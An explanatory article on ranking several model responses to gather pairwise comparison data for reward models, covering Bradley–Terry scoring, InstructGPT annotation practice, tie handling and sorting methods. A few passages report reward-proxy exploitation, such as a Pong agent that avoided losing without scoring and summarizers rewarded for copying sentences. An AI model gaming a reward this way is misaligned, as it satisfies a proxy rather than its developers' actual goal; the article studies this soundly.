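# Ranking several model responses at once to collect comparison data for reward models

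## Reward models and the comparisons they learn from

A reward model is a neural network that takes in a prompt (the input a person gives a language model) and one response to it, and outputs a single number, the response's score. A higher score predicts that people will like the response better. Developers use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which adjusts a language model after its first round of training so that its responses come closer to what people want. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI applied RLHF to its GPT-3 models to produce InstructGPT. Human judges preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

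A reward model's score stands in for a goal that nobody can write down as a formula, such as striking the right tone in a letter of condolence. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes reward models as proxies for the objective that a designer has in mind. In RLHF, the proxy comes from people's judgements. Annotators, who may be paid or volunteers, need time to read responses before judging them, so developers have looked for ways to get more data from that time. One way is to have an annotator rank several responses to the same prompt from best to worst, then extract every pairwise comparison that the ranking implies.

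### How a score changes a language model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides the process into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect people's preferences and train a reward model on them. Finally, the language model responds to prompts, the reward model scores each response, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the language model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely.

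The reward model usually starts as a language model too. Developers replace its final layer, which predicts the next word, with a small one that outputs a number. Automatic scoring matters because the third step uses far more responses than people could read. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a model to continue a passage in a cheerful or a descriptive style with 5,000 human judgements and 2 million scored responses, or 400 responses for each judgement.

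The drawback of that leverage is that the reward model's scores are guesses for responses unlike any that people have judged. For example, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained a program to play the video game Pong and collected comparisons only at the beginning of training. The learned reward captured only part of the game, and in some runs the program avoided losing points but never scored, which led to extremely long volleys.

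Ziegler and colleagues used two safeguards. One is a penalty for drifting away from the original language model. If $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for response $y$ to prompt $x$, the algorithm maximises

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\rho(y|x)},$$

where $\rho$ gives the probability of the response under the original model, $\pi$ gives its probability under the model in training, and the constant $\beta$ sets how much drift costs. A response that has become about 2.7 times as likely as it was (a factor of $e$) loses $\beta$ points. The other safeguard is fresh data: they kept asking people to judge responses from the current version of the model and retrained the reward model as they went. On summaries of posts from the website Reddit, annotators preferred the model trained with fresh data 71% of the time. On the style tasks it made no visible difference. Where it does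 help, a developer needs new judgements again and again, and the speed at which annotators produce them starts to matter.

### Why annotators compare responses

Reward models can learn from comparisons, which people make more consistently than they give scores. Ziegler and colleagues asked people for absolute scores in early experiments and found that they struggled to make consistent fine-grained distinctions. Christiano and colleagues had found that people gave consistent comparisons of video clips much more easily than consistent scores. This is to be expected, because consistent scoring requires every annotator to remember and apply the same fixed scale over time, while a comparison requires only the two responses in front of them.

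The remark by Ziegler and colleagues appears in a footnote without figures, which adds that on synthetic tasks comparisons were *almost* as useful as numbers. Christiano and colleagues ran a fuller test, in which they replaced the comparisons with the true total reward of each clip. On simulated robots, comparisons worked much better, probably because the rewards varied so much in size that the numbers were hard to predict. On Atari games, neither kind of data was consistently better. Because the true rewards contained no scoring errors, human inconsistency cannot explain the result on robots, so that result is a second, separate reason to prefer comparisons.

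Researchers still collect scores. Ouyang and colleagues asked annotators to rate the overall quality of responses from 1 to 7 when they evaluated their finished models. In *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, Lambert observes that almost everyone trains on pairs and keeps ratings as additional data.

Comparisons record which response an annotator preferred, but not how good either response was. An annotator who picks the less bad of two wrong answers produces the same record as one who picks an excellent answer over a good one. Annotators may also prefer a response that is false. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of an annotator who rewards confidence in a wrong answer. The reward model will learn to reward that confidence too.

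### From wins and losses to scores

Comparisons record only which response won, so training needs a rule that connects wins to scores. Nearly all reward models use one that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Their model assumes that each item has a hidden strength, and that the chance of item $i$ beating item $j$ is the strength of $i$ divided by the two strengths added together. If one writes each strength as $e^{r}$, where the score $r$ can be any number, the Bradley–Terry model becomes

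$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i}+e^{r_j}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}}.$$

The chance that response $i$ beats response $j$ is the logistic function of the score of $i$ minus the score of $j$. Suppose the first response has a score of 2 and the second a score of 1. Then $e^2$ is about 7.39 and $e^1$ about 2.72. Dividing 7.39 by their sum, 10.11, gives 0.73, so the model predicts that annotators will choose the first response 73% of the time. Equal scores give 50%, a difference of 2 gives 88%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%.

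The predicted preference depends only on the difference between two scores, so scores of 102 and 101 give the same 73% as scores of 2 and 1. A score of 4 therefore means nothing without the scores of other responses. For the same reason, developers often shift all the scores by a constant before reinforcement learning begins. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings is used to estimate who will win.

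Training uses the formula to infer scores from annotators' choices. The network scores both responses in a comparison, the formula turns the difference into a probability, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the annotator's actual choice. With a difference of 1, the loss is 0.31 if the annotator chose the response with the higher score and 1.31 if they chose the other. Each training step adjusts the weights to reduce this loss, and over many comparisons the scores spread out until the differences between them fit how often annotators chose each response. If annotators choose response A over response B in 73 cases out of 100, the best-fitting difference is about 1. Disagreement among annotators is therefore useful, because it trains the network to give similar scores to responses that are close in quality.

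Reward models do not fit the comparison data perfectly. Ouyang and colleagues split their annotators into five groups and trained reward models on the comparisons from four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of annotators in the training groups 72.4% of the time and those of the group left out 69.6% of the time.

The model assumes, among other things, that the chance of a mistake approaches zero as the gap between two items' scores grows. At a difference of 5, the formula gives the better item a 99.3% chance of being chosen, but a tired annotator can click the wrong button however obvious the answer is. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which lowers the 99.3% to 94.4% and keeps any prediction from exceeding 95%.

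The second assumption is that one number per response is enough. If A scores 1 above B, and B scores 1 above C, then A must score 2 above C and beat it 88% of the time. No set of scores can reproduce the circular preferences of an annotator who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A; the best the network can do is give all three the same score. In the lecture, Lambert lists circular preferences as one way real preferences depart from the theory, along with preferences that drift during labelling or depend on how someone frames the question. In the book, Lambert nonetheless calls the formula a useful approximation that often works well. Circular preferences matter when choosing between pairs and rankings, because an annotator who ranks responses from best to worst cannot express them, so the ranking task imposes the same kind of order that the reward model assumes.

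### One pair per prompt, or K responses

In the simplest design, an annotator sees a prompt and two responses and says which is better. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), for example, collected 40,476 samples for *HelpSteer3-Preference*, an open dataset from NVIDIA. Each sample had two responses from different language models. Three to five annotators independently judged each sample on a six-step scale, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", and wrote a sentence or two to justify their choice. The scale had no step for a tie, but annotators could declare that neither response was valid, in which case the team dropped the sample. For each remaining sample, the team kept the three judgements that agreed most closely. It dropped the sample if even those differed widely, and otherwise averaged them. This process produces one well-supported comparison per prompt.

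The other design shows an annotator K responses to the same prompt and asks for a ranking of all of them. Pairing each response with the K−1 others counts every pair twice, so K responses contain K(K−1)/2 pairs, also written C(K,2). That is 1 pair for two responses, 6 for four and 36 for nine. The design is appealing because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of K, while the number of responses to read grows only in proportion to K.

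A best-of-K choice falls between a pairwise comparison and a full ranking. The annotator picks a favourite and leaves the others unordered. With four responses, this gives the preference in three of the six pairs, since the favourite beats each of the others.

### The two designs from 2017 to 2022

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind collected comparisons between pairs of video clips. Each clip lasted one to two seconds and showed a simulated robot moving or a program playing an Atari game. Annotators took three to five seconds on average to answer. They could also call the clips equal, which counted as half a win for each, or impossible to compare, in which case the researchers discarded the pair. About 700 comparisons were enough for the robot tasks, and the Atari games took 5,500.

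Annotators have to read a text prompt before they can judge any response to it. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI gave this as their reason for showing four responses at a time, since the time spent reading the prompt is then spread over more responses. Annotators picked the best of the four. For training, the researchers set the probability of each pick to $e^{r}$ for the chosen response divided by the sum of $e^{r}$ over all four, where $r$ is the reward model's score for a response. With two responses, this formula is the Bradley–Terry model, and the Plackett–Luce model extends it to complete rankings. The researchers collected 5,000 such choices for each style task and 60,000 for summaries.

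A year later, much the same team returned to pairwise comparisons. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) released 64,832 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. People preferred the summaries from their 1.3-billion-parameter model to those written by the posters 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger trained only to imitate human-written summaries, so careful work with pairs evidently more than made up for the smaller size.

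In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues had annotators rank four to nine responses per prompt for InstructGPT, citing speed. Their reward model learned from about 33,000 training prompts, which covered a much wider range of tasks than summarization. Several of the researchers had also worked on the 2020 project, so they had first-hand experience with the pair method.

Datasets from 2025 and 2026 use both designs. *HelpSteer3-Preference* and *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) put two responses side by side. For a model that handles images and text, *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) had annotators compare and rank several candidates. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) uses a design between the two, with one accepted response and usually two or three rejected ones for each prompt, which gave 5,386 pairs from 2,243 prompts.

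## Sampling the responses and ranking them

A language model first writes K responses to the same prompt, and an annotator then ranks them. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and picks each token at random, with likely tokens coming up more often. It therefore gives a different response each time it runs on a prompt, and a developer who wants four responses can run it four times. A setting called the temperature controls how much the responses vary. Lower temperatures make likely tokens even more likely, so the responses are more similar.

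For their best-of-four tasks, Ziegler and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.7, or 0.5 for summaries of news articles. To show annotators finished text, they drew samples for the style tasks until one had a full stop between its 16th and 24th token, then cut the text there. Summaries needed a line break between the 55th and 75th token. This also made the responses in a set similar in length, so annotators had less opportunity to favour one simply because it was longer.

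### Which model writes the responses

The simplest source of responses is the original language model, before reinforcement learning. Annotators can then finish their work before that training starts, but the reward model learns nothing from the responses that the language model generates later.

To collect fresh data, Ziegler and colleagues sampled from the model as it changed, with annotators working while training ran. Suppose $N_0$ is the number of judgements available at the start, $N_r$ is the total they planned to collect, and $N$ is the number of responses in the whole training run, which was 2 million. Before the model wrote its $n$-th response, they required

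$$l(n) = N_0 + (N_r - N_0)\left(1 - \left(1 - \frac{n}{N}\right)^2\right)$$

judgements. This schedule puts most of the work early. Halfway through training, annotators have supplied three quarters of the judgements that remained at the start. Training paused whenever they fell behind. The team retrained the reward model 19 times along the way, each time starting again from the original language model and using every judgement so far.

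Some sets of four contained two responses from the original model and two from the current one. The team used these sets to measure how often annotators preferred the current model, then added them to the training data.

The paper compares two summarizers, each trained with 60,000 judgements, to test whether fresh data helped. One used judgements collected throughout training, and the other used only judgements of the original model's summaries. For each of 1,024 texts, three people compared the two summaries, and the majority decided which was better. The fresh-data model won on 64% of Reddit posts and 65% of news articles, according to the paper's table of results. The paper's introduction gives 71% for Reddit, so the size of the advantage is unclear.

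In the same evaluation, a model trained with 60,000 fresh judgements lost to one trained with 30,000 on 60% of Reddit posts, although more data should not make a model worse. The choice of posts can explain only about three percentage points in either direction, so most of the gap probably comes from chance differences between training runs. The team noted that runs varied considerably and that repeating them with human annotators was expensive. The two results for summaries point the same way, but they call for caution because each rests on very few runs. On the style tasks, the fresh-data model won only 50% of comparisons for cheerful text and 52% for descriptive text.

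Sampling from a changing model also made the work harder to manage. Data collection, reward modelling and reinforcement learning ran together, so a bug in one would stop all three. Quality control also became harder. Scale AI, which supplied the annotators, mixed in test questions on which several trusted annotators had agreed, and removed people who did badly on them. The responses in these questions came from the original model, so they became easier to tell apart from those in the real comparisons as the current model changed. By the time Scale AI identified a poor annotator, the reward model might already have learned from their answers.

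Ziegler and colleagues concluded that working in batches was the better compromise. A developer collects judgements on the original model's responses, trains a reward model on them, and runs reinforcement learning with that reward model fixed. The developer then samples responses from the improved model for the next batch. Each batch can take as long as quality control requires.

Ouyang and colleagues, who developed InstructGPT, describe the same cycle, in which they could repeat data collection and reinforcement learning with the latest model. In practice, most of their responses came from models that had only learned to imitate annotators' responses, and some came from models that had already been through reinforcement learning. They do not report testing this mixture against others.

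### How far apart the responses should be

Responses that one model writes to one prompt are often close in quality, and people make more mistakes when the responses are close. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, put numbers on this. They assume that every response has a true score, and that an annotator picks the better of two responses with probability

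$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\Delta}},$$

where $\Delta$ is the gap between the two scores and $\beta$ measures the annotator's skill. An annotator with $\beta = 0$ guesses, and one with a very large $\beta$ is almost always right. Setting $\beta$ to 1 gives the Bradley–Terry model.

They then suppose that the scores of one model's responses to a prompt follow a normal distribution. In their example, annotators initially label 67.5% of pairs correctly. Accuracy rises to 72.5% when the variance of the scores doubles, 77.8% when it quadruples, and 84.3% when it is ten times as large. Accuracy depends only on the product of the scores' standard deviation and the annotator's skill, $\beta$, so doubling either has the same effect. A developer can therefore improve the labels by finding better annotators or by showing them responses that vary more in quality.

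The example extends easily from pairs to larger sets. The average gap between two responses stays the same however many the annotator sees, because any two from a random set are a random pair, but the gap between neighbours in the ranking shrinks. If the scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, two responses are 1.13 apart on average. With four responses, the best and worst are 2.06 apart on average, or 0.69 for each step down the ranking. With nine, they are 2.97 apart, or 0.37 for each step.

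Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the better response wins 76% of the time at a gap of 1.13, 67% at 0.69 and 59% at 0.37. Someone who ranks nine responses therefore has to judge eight neighbouring pairs that are fairly close to even, along with easy pairs such as the best and the worst, where the better response wins 95% of the time. The exact figures depend on the bell curve and the standard deviation, but neighbours get closer as a developer adds responses from the same source.

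Sun and colleagues also tested how the spread between paired responses affects training. They had language models write ten responses to each prompt and scored them with an existing reward model. They then built one dataset from the two middle-ranked responses and another from the best and worst. New reward models trained on the middle pairs often failed to help pick better responses, while those trained on the widely spaced pairs did much better. Randomly chosen pairs had about the same average gap as the middle pairs, so training on two randomly sampled responses may work almost as poorly.

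These experiments also used the existing reward model, with random errors added, to simulate the annotators. The results therefore show what happens if people err in the way the formula assumes, and they do not cover rankings of more than two responses. A developer cannot copy the widely spaced design directly, because choosing the best and worst of ten responses already requires a reward model.

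As a remedy, Sun and colleagues propose comparing responses to different prompts, which are further apart on average. This helps little with ranking, where the K responses share a prompt so that the annotator has to read it only once. A developer can instead sample responses from several models or from versions of one model saved at different points in training, as Ouyang and colleagues did to some extent. But models differ in style as well as quality, so a reward model might learn to recognise the stronger model's style instead of what makes its responses better.

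Very wide score gaps are also a problem because they are hard to measure. A response that wins 99.9% of the time has a score about 6.9 higher than its rival's, and one that wins 99.99% of the time has a score about 9.2 higher, but a few thousand comparisons can hardly distinguish the two. Sun and colleagues find in their theoretical analysis that comparisons should involve responses that are relatively close in score. Their two findings favor opposite choices, since close pairs produce more errors and distant pairs give little information about the size of the gap. A set of several responses with a reasonable spread of scores contains both kinds of pairs, which is an argument for showing annotators more than two responses at once.

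### How annotators ranked responses for InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and through Scale AI, using a screening test. Candidates flagged prompts and responses that might provoke strong negative feelings, such as violent or political ones, and ranked several responses to each of a set of prompts. The researchers compared the flags and rankings with their own. Candidates also wrote responses to sensitive prompts, which the researchers graded from 1 to 7, and named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to identify sensitive speech. The researchers asked about topics and groups because they wanted a team that could spot offensive content in many areas, but the law did not allow them to hire contractors by demographic group.

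The researchers looked for about 75% agreement on the flags and on the rankings, and an average of 6 out of 7 for the written responses, but they used their judgement rather than a strict pass mark. A test like this favours people who already rank responses as the researchers would. It may make the data more consistent, but it also narrows the range of opinion that the reward model learns from. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure aligns the model with the preferences of a specific group, mostly their annotators and themselves.

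A ranking task began with a prompt. Half of the prompts in the reward model's training data had 64 tokens or fewer, roughly a short paragraph, though the longest had about 2,000. Many came from customers who had typed them into an earlier version of the model. The annotator had to work out what the customer wanted, which was not always explicit. For example, a prompt might contain several film reviews, each followed by a label such as "positive", and end with an unlabeled review. The annotator was supposed to see that the customer wanted the missing label. If the task was very unclear, the annotator skipped it.

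The annotator then read the responses, of which there were between four and nine. Each could be up to 1,000 tokens long. The interface asked for an overall quality rating from 1 to 7 for every response, and for answers to yes-or-no questions. Table fields in the published list cover whether the response:

- failed to follow the instruction, or satisfied a constraint that the customer had set
- made up facts
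- was inappropriate for a customer assistant
- contained sexual or violent content
- encouraged violence, abuse, terrorism or self-harm, or failed to discourage them
- denigrated a protected class
- gave harmful advice
- expressed an opinion or a moral judgement

Earlier in the project, annotators answered a broader question about whether a response was potentially harmful. The researchers dropped it because it required too much speculation about how customers would use the text. The narrower questions cover only the text itself.

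Annotators rated each response separately, then ranked the whole set. The ratings give a rough order to start from, but they cannot replace the ranking when there are nine responses, because at least two must share one of the seven ratings. Ouyang and colleagues describe the ratings and the yes-or-no questions as part of the evaluation of their finished models. All annotators used the same interface, but its fields changed during the project, so the questions that accompanied any particular ranking in the training data may have been different.

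The instructions for another of their tasks show how annotators were to combine several ratings into one ranking. In that task, models were given the start of a sentence, sometimes a rude one, and had to continue it respectfully. Annotators rated how toxic each continuation was and how naturally it followed, then ranked all the continuations on the last page. If every continuation was plausible, differences in toxicity took priority, so a slightly less natural continuation would rank above a slightly more toxic one.

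For the main task, annotators had to weigh helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. The published instructions give truthfulness and harmlessness priority in most cases, except when one response is much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about a high-stakes matter such as medical or legal advice. If two responses were about equally helpful but flawed in different ways, annotators were to rank lower the one more likely to harm the customer in practice, or mark a tie if that was unclear. For borderline cases, the instructions suggest asking which response one would rather get from a customer assistant.

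These instructions come from the final evaluations. When annotators ranked responses to train the reward model, OpenAI told them to put helpfulness first. Given the same responses to a customer's harmful request, the same annotator could therefore rank a refusal last for training and first for evaluation.

Annotators could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room, and the researchers rewrote instructions that proved confusing. All 19 annotators who answered an anonymous survey agreed that the instructions were clear, and six of them said the task was repetitive. The survey was voluntary, so these annotators may have been more content than those who did not answer.

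Unlike many pairwise tasks, this procedure lets annotators mark ties. In *Comparison Labeling Instructions* (Lambert, 2023), for example, annotators compare two chatbot responses on a slider from 1 to 8, which has no middle. An annotator who thinks the responses are equally good must choose 4 or 5, so the reward model learns from a slight preference that the annotator did not hold. OpenAI left ties out of the reward model's training data, which avoids that problem but discards the information that two responses were about equally good.

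The two sets of instructions also differ in the standard annotators use. Lambert asks annotators which response they personally find more useful, while OpenAI's annotators had to judge on behalf of a customer, according to rules. Such rules should make annotators agree more often, but also put more of the researchers' own views into the rankings.

### Choosing the best, or the best and the worst

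Ranking every response takes annotators more effort than the best-of-four task that Ziegler and colleagues used, which requires only one decision. The instructions for that task were a few lines long. For cheerful text, annotators were to choose the most positive and happy continuation, considering the mood of the characters and the narrator, and never to choose a sexually explicit or offensive one. For summaries, they were to choose one that was useful, stated the important points accurately and made sense on its own. Annotators also learned from dozens of examples labelled by the researchers, so the written instructions did not define the task completely.

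An earlier version of the task asked annotators to rate responses from 1 to 10. Ratings can contain more information than a choice, but they made the annotators' work hard to check. Two careful annotators could agree on the order of the responses and still use different parts of the scale. Many ratings clustered around a few values such as 7 and 8, so an annotator who just typed those numbers could pass the checks. Ratings also drifted during training, because annotators adjusted to the typical quality of the current model's responses. A choice among four responses avoids all three problems because it records only how the responses compare with each other.

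Even this simple task left room for shortcuts. The summarizers that Ziegler and colleagues trained mostly copied whole sentences from the source, 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles. Annotators preferred these summaries to those written by people in 96% and 84% of cases respectively. Annotators had instructions to penalise inaccuracy but none about copying. A copied sentence is usually accurate, and an annotator can check for copying much faster than for accuracy. The researchers thought that some annotators had checked for copying instead, and that the reward model had learned to reward something other than what they intended. Annotators who have to read nine responses have even more reason to use a quick test.

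The researchers also found the task ambiguous. When all four summaries have faults, such as one leaving out an important point and another getting a name wrong, the annotator has to decide which fault is worse. The researchers suggested asking people to describe or correct a problem with a summary instead, since two people who disagree about the worst problem may still agree that a given problem exists. This would replace the comparison, so it does not help someone who needs rankings.

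In a task between the best-of-K choice and the full ranking, the annotator picks the best and worst responses, which places all the others between them. For four responses, this settles five of the six pairs, leaving only the order of the middle two undecided. For nine responses, it settles 15 of the 36. The table below gives the number of possible answers in each task, without ties, and the number of pairs that an answer settles.

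| Task | Answers, K = 4 | Pairs settled, K = 4 | Answers, K = 9 | Pairs settled, K = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of K | 4 | 3 | 9 | 8 |
| Best and worst | 12 | 5 | 72 | 15 |
| Full ranking | 24 | 6 | 362,880 | 36 |

Asking for only the best and worst responses is attractive when there are four, because it orders five of the six pairs and spares annotators from comparing the middle two, which is often the hardest comparison. With nine responses, it leaves 21 of the 36 pairs unordered.

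*Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (2019) compared rankings with best-of-K choices on a driving task and on Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a program lands a spacecraft. An algorithm learned the reward from 25 questions, each offering three or five options. With either number of options, it learned significantly faster from rankings than from best-of-K choices. Ranking three options worked as well as choosing the best of five. This is consistent with the number of possible answers, since three options can be ordered in six ways and a choice among five has five outcomes. The options were behaviours of simulated vehicles. With text, each extra option also adds reading time, which would probably strengthen the case for ranking three over choosing from five.

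### Building a ranking from pairwise questions

An annotator who ranks responses on a screen, for example by dragging them into a column, typically places them one at a time, comparing each new response with some of those already in the column. The developer sees only the final order, not these comparisons. A sorting procedure makes the comparisons explicit by showing the annotator two responses at a time and using each answer to choose the next pair.

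*Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2024) introduced LiRE, a procedure that builds a ranked list from pairwise comparisons, and applied it to short recordings of simulated robots, such as a robot arm pressing a button. The annotator sees two recordings and says which is better, or that they are equally good. LiRE begins with a single recording and adds others by binary search, so each question roughly halves the number of places where the new recording could go. If the list contains A, B and C, from worst to best, the annotator first compares a new recording, D, with B. If D is better, the annotator then compares it with C, and the answer fixes D's place. If D and B are equally good, D joins B in a group and the search ends early.

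K responses can be ordered in K! (K factorial) ways, which is 24 for four responses and 362,880 for nine. A question with two possible answers is guaranteed to rule out at most half of the remaining orders, so a procedure that always finds the right order must sometimes ask at least $\log_2(K!)$ questions. This is 4.6 for four responses and 18.5 for nine, which round up to 5 and 19 questions.

Binary search comes close to this. Adding a response to a list of $m$ requires at most $\log_2(m+1)$ questions, rounded up. For nine responses, the additions take at most 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 3 and 4 questions, or 21 in total. Asking about every pair would take 36. For four responses, binary search takes at most five questions instead of six.

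The saving grows with the length of the list. A list of 100 takes at most 573 questions and contains 4,950 pairs, so the developer gets more than eight pairs per question. However, those questions cover only 100 responses, while 573 separate pairs could cover up to 1,146. The number of responses per question, which Choi and colleagues call sample diversity, falls as the list grows. They therefore also tried a version that limits the number of questions per list and starts a new list when it reaches the limit.

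The extra pairs depend on preferences being transitive, that is, never circular, and on the annotator's answers being right. Suppose a new response is better than all seven in a ranked list. The procedure first compares it with the fourth. If the annotator clicks the wrong button but answers every later comparison correctly, the new response lands just below the fourth, and four of the extracted pairs are wrong. The same mistake in a separate pairwise comparison would make only one pair wrong.

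This matters less if mistakes happen mainly between responses of similar quality, as Sun and colleagues assume. The new response is usually compared first with one from the middle of the list, and the two are likely to be far apart in quality unless the new one belongs there. Mistakes will then mostly come near the end of the search and move the response by only a place or two. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that transitivity may not always hold, but report that LiRE remained effective when they added errors to simulated answers and when real people answered the questions. They used recordings of robots, though, and an annotator can rewatch two short clips far more quickly than reread two long texts.

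Minyoung Hwang and colleagues presented an earlier method of this kind, SeqRank, in 2023, and Choi and colleagues use it for comparison. SeqRank compares each new recording with one from earlier in the sequence. If B beats A and C then beats B, C must also beat A, so two questions give three pairs. The lists stay short because an answer that does not extend the chain gives no additional pair. SeqRank obtains about 1.39 pairs per question on average, while in LiRE the number rises with the length of the list.

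Sorting and single-screen ranking both produce an order of K responses. Sorting also records which pairs the annotator judged, so the developer knows which pairs follow only by transitivity. For nine responses, that is at least 15 of the 36 pairs. With single-screen ranking, the developer cannot tell which pairs the annotator looked at closely.

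## From one ranking to a set of labelled pairs

A ranking gives each of K responses a position. Most reward models learn from pairs, so a short program converts the positions into pairwise comparisons. For each pair of responses, it labels the one with the better position "preferred" and the other "rejected", and stores both with the prompt.

```
input:  prompt x, responses y[1..K], positions pos[1..K]
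        (1 = best, equal positions = tie)

for i = 1 to K-1:
    for j = i+1 to K:
        if pos[i] < pos[j]:
            store (x, preferred = y[i], rejected = y[j])
        else if pos[j] < pos[i]:
            store (x, preferred = y[j], rejected = y[i])
        else:
            apply the rule for ties to y[i] and y[j]
```

Suppose an annotator puts response B first and D second, and ties A and C for third place. The program goes through six pairs:

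| Pair | Positions | Preferred | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 3, 1 | B | A |
| A, C | 3, 3 | tie | tie |
| A, D | 3, 2 | D | A |
| B, C | 1, 3 | B | C |
| B, D | 1, 2 | B | D |
| C, D | 3, 2 | D | C |

The result is five strict pairs and one tie.

The program needs valid positions. In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026) had a vision-language model, which takes in images as well as text, rank pictures of a simulated robot arm at work. They threw out every answer that was not a valid ranking. They also point out that splitting a ranking into pairs keeps the data but discards its joint structure, which affects whether training can treat the pairs as independent observations.

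### What to do with a tie

The simplest way to handle ties is to drop the tied pairs, as Ouyang and colleagues did even though their interface encouraged annotators to mark ties. A group of $t$ tied responses removes $t(t-1)/2$ pairs, so if an annotator sorts nine responses into three groups of three tied responses, 27 of the 36 pairs remain.

A developer can instead keep the tie and train the reward model towards a 50% chance for each response. OpenAI researchers did this for a version of GPT-3 that answers questions with the help of a web browser, as *WebGPT* (2021) describes. If $d$ is the gap between the two scores and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, the loss for a tie is

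$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(d) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(-d).$$

The loss on a tied pair is lowest, at 0.69, when the two scores are equal. It rises to 0.81 when the scores differ by 1 and to 1.13 when they differ by 2, so training pulls the two scores together.

The two options lead to different gaps. Suppose annotators compare a careful kind of response with a sloppier kind 100 times, preferring the careful one 50 times and the sloppy one 10 times, and calling the other 40 ties. If the developer drops the ties, the careful kind wins 50 of 60 comparisons, or 83%, and the best-fitting gap is 1.61. If each tie counts as half a win for each side, the careful kind wins 70 of 100, and the gap is 0.85, just over half as wide. A wider gap justifies more drift from the original language model during reinforcement learning.

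*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) defends dropping ties for a different task, finding out which of two models people prefer. It argues that decisive judgements contain the most information per judgement about which side is ahead, so adding ties can only dilute that information. This is sound for that task, and in the example above the careful kind comes out ahead under either rule. But a reward model also has to learn how far ahead the careful kind is, and the 40 ties are evidence about that.

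Dropping a tie does less harm in a ranking than in a single comparison. In the worked example, the tied responses A and C both lost to B and D. Training on the five strict pairs lowers both scores, and pushes the higher one down harder, so the scores tend to converge even without the tie. When two responses appear in only one comparison and the annotator marks it as a tie, dropping it leaves no training data for either response.

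How to treat ties depends on why annotators mark them. If they have read both responses and found them equally good, 50% is the right target. If they are tired and want to finish a set of nine, 50% targets will push together scores that should differ, while dropping the tied pairs only loses some data. In either case, breaking ties by the order in which the responses are stored is a mistake, because it gives the reward model labels that no annotator chose.

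### How many pairs each kind of answer gives

The table extends the earlier counts for four and nine responses to every K from 2 to 9, assuming no ties:

| K | Full ranking, K(K−1)/2 | Best only, K−1 | Best and worst, 2K−3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| 5 | 10 | 4 | 7 |
| 6 | 15 | 5 | 9 |
| 7 | 21 | 6 | 11 |
| 8 | 28 | 7 | 13 |
| 9 | 36 | 8 | 15 |

In the last column, the best response wins K−1 pairs and the worst loses K−1. Both counts include the pair of best and worst, so the total is 2(K−1)−1 = 2K−3. With three responses, these pairs already give a full ranking.

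When an annotator picks only the best of K responses, the others are unordered rather than tied, because the annotator has not said that they are equally good. A developer can safely store the favourite at position 1 and all the others at position 2 if the extraction program drops ties. If the program gives ties a training target of 50%, a best-of-four choice will produce three false labels alongside its three true ones.

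A related mistake can occur when the annotator has not seen every response. *LA-MARRVEL* (2025) describes a system that combines several incomplete rankings of the genes that might cause a patient's rare disease. In this system, a gene that appears in a ranking beats every gene missing from it, and two missing genes are not compared with each other. The same rule works for a best-of-K choice, because the annotator read all K responses before choosing. But if the annotator saw only four of nine responses, the rule would record losses for five responses that nobody had judged.

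Further questions can fill in an incomplete order. In best-worst scaling, an annotator names the best and worst item in a small set, usually four. *Baby Bear* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2024) turns this into a sorting method. The annotator names the best and worst of four items, then sees those two again with two new ones. Items that beat the best go into an upper group, items that lose to the worst go into a lower group, and the rest go into a middle group. Repeating the process within each group gives 27 groups after three rounds. Any two items from different groups form a strict pair, and items in the same group remain unordered.

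When Amazon product reviews were sorted by how positive they were, customers' star ratings generally rose from group to group. But Han and colleagues judged the method too expensive for large jobs, citing earlier work in which best-worst scaling took about 4.5 times as long as assigning categories. A developer with four responses per prompt has little need for the method, since only one pair lacks a label.

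### Pairs that cannot contradict each other

All the pairs from one ranking are consistent with a single order. An annotator who judges A against B, B against C, and C against A separately can answer in eight ways, two of which are circular. Ranking the same three responses without ties allows only the other six. The share of possible pairwise answer patterns that correspond to a ranking falls quickly as K grows. It is 24 of 64 for four responses, and 362,880 of about 69 billion, or roughly one in 190,000, for nine.

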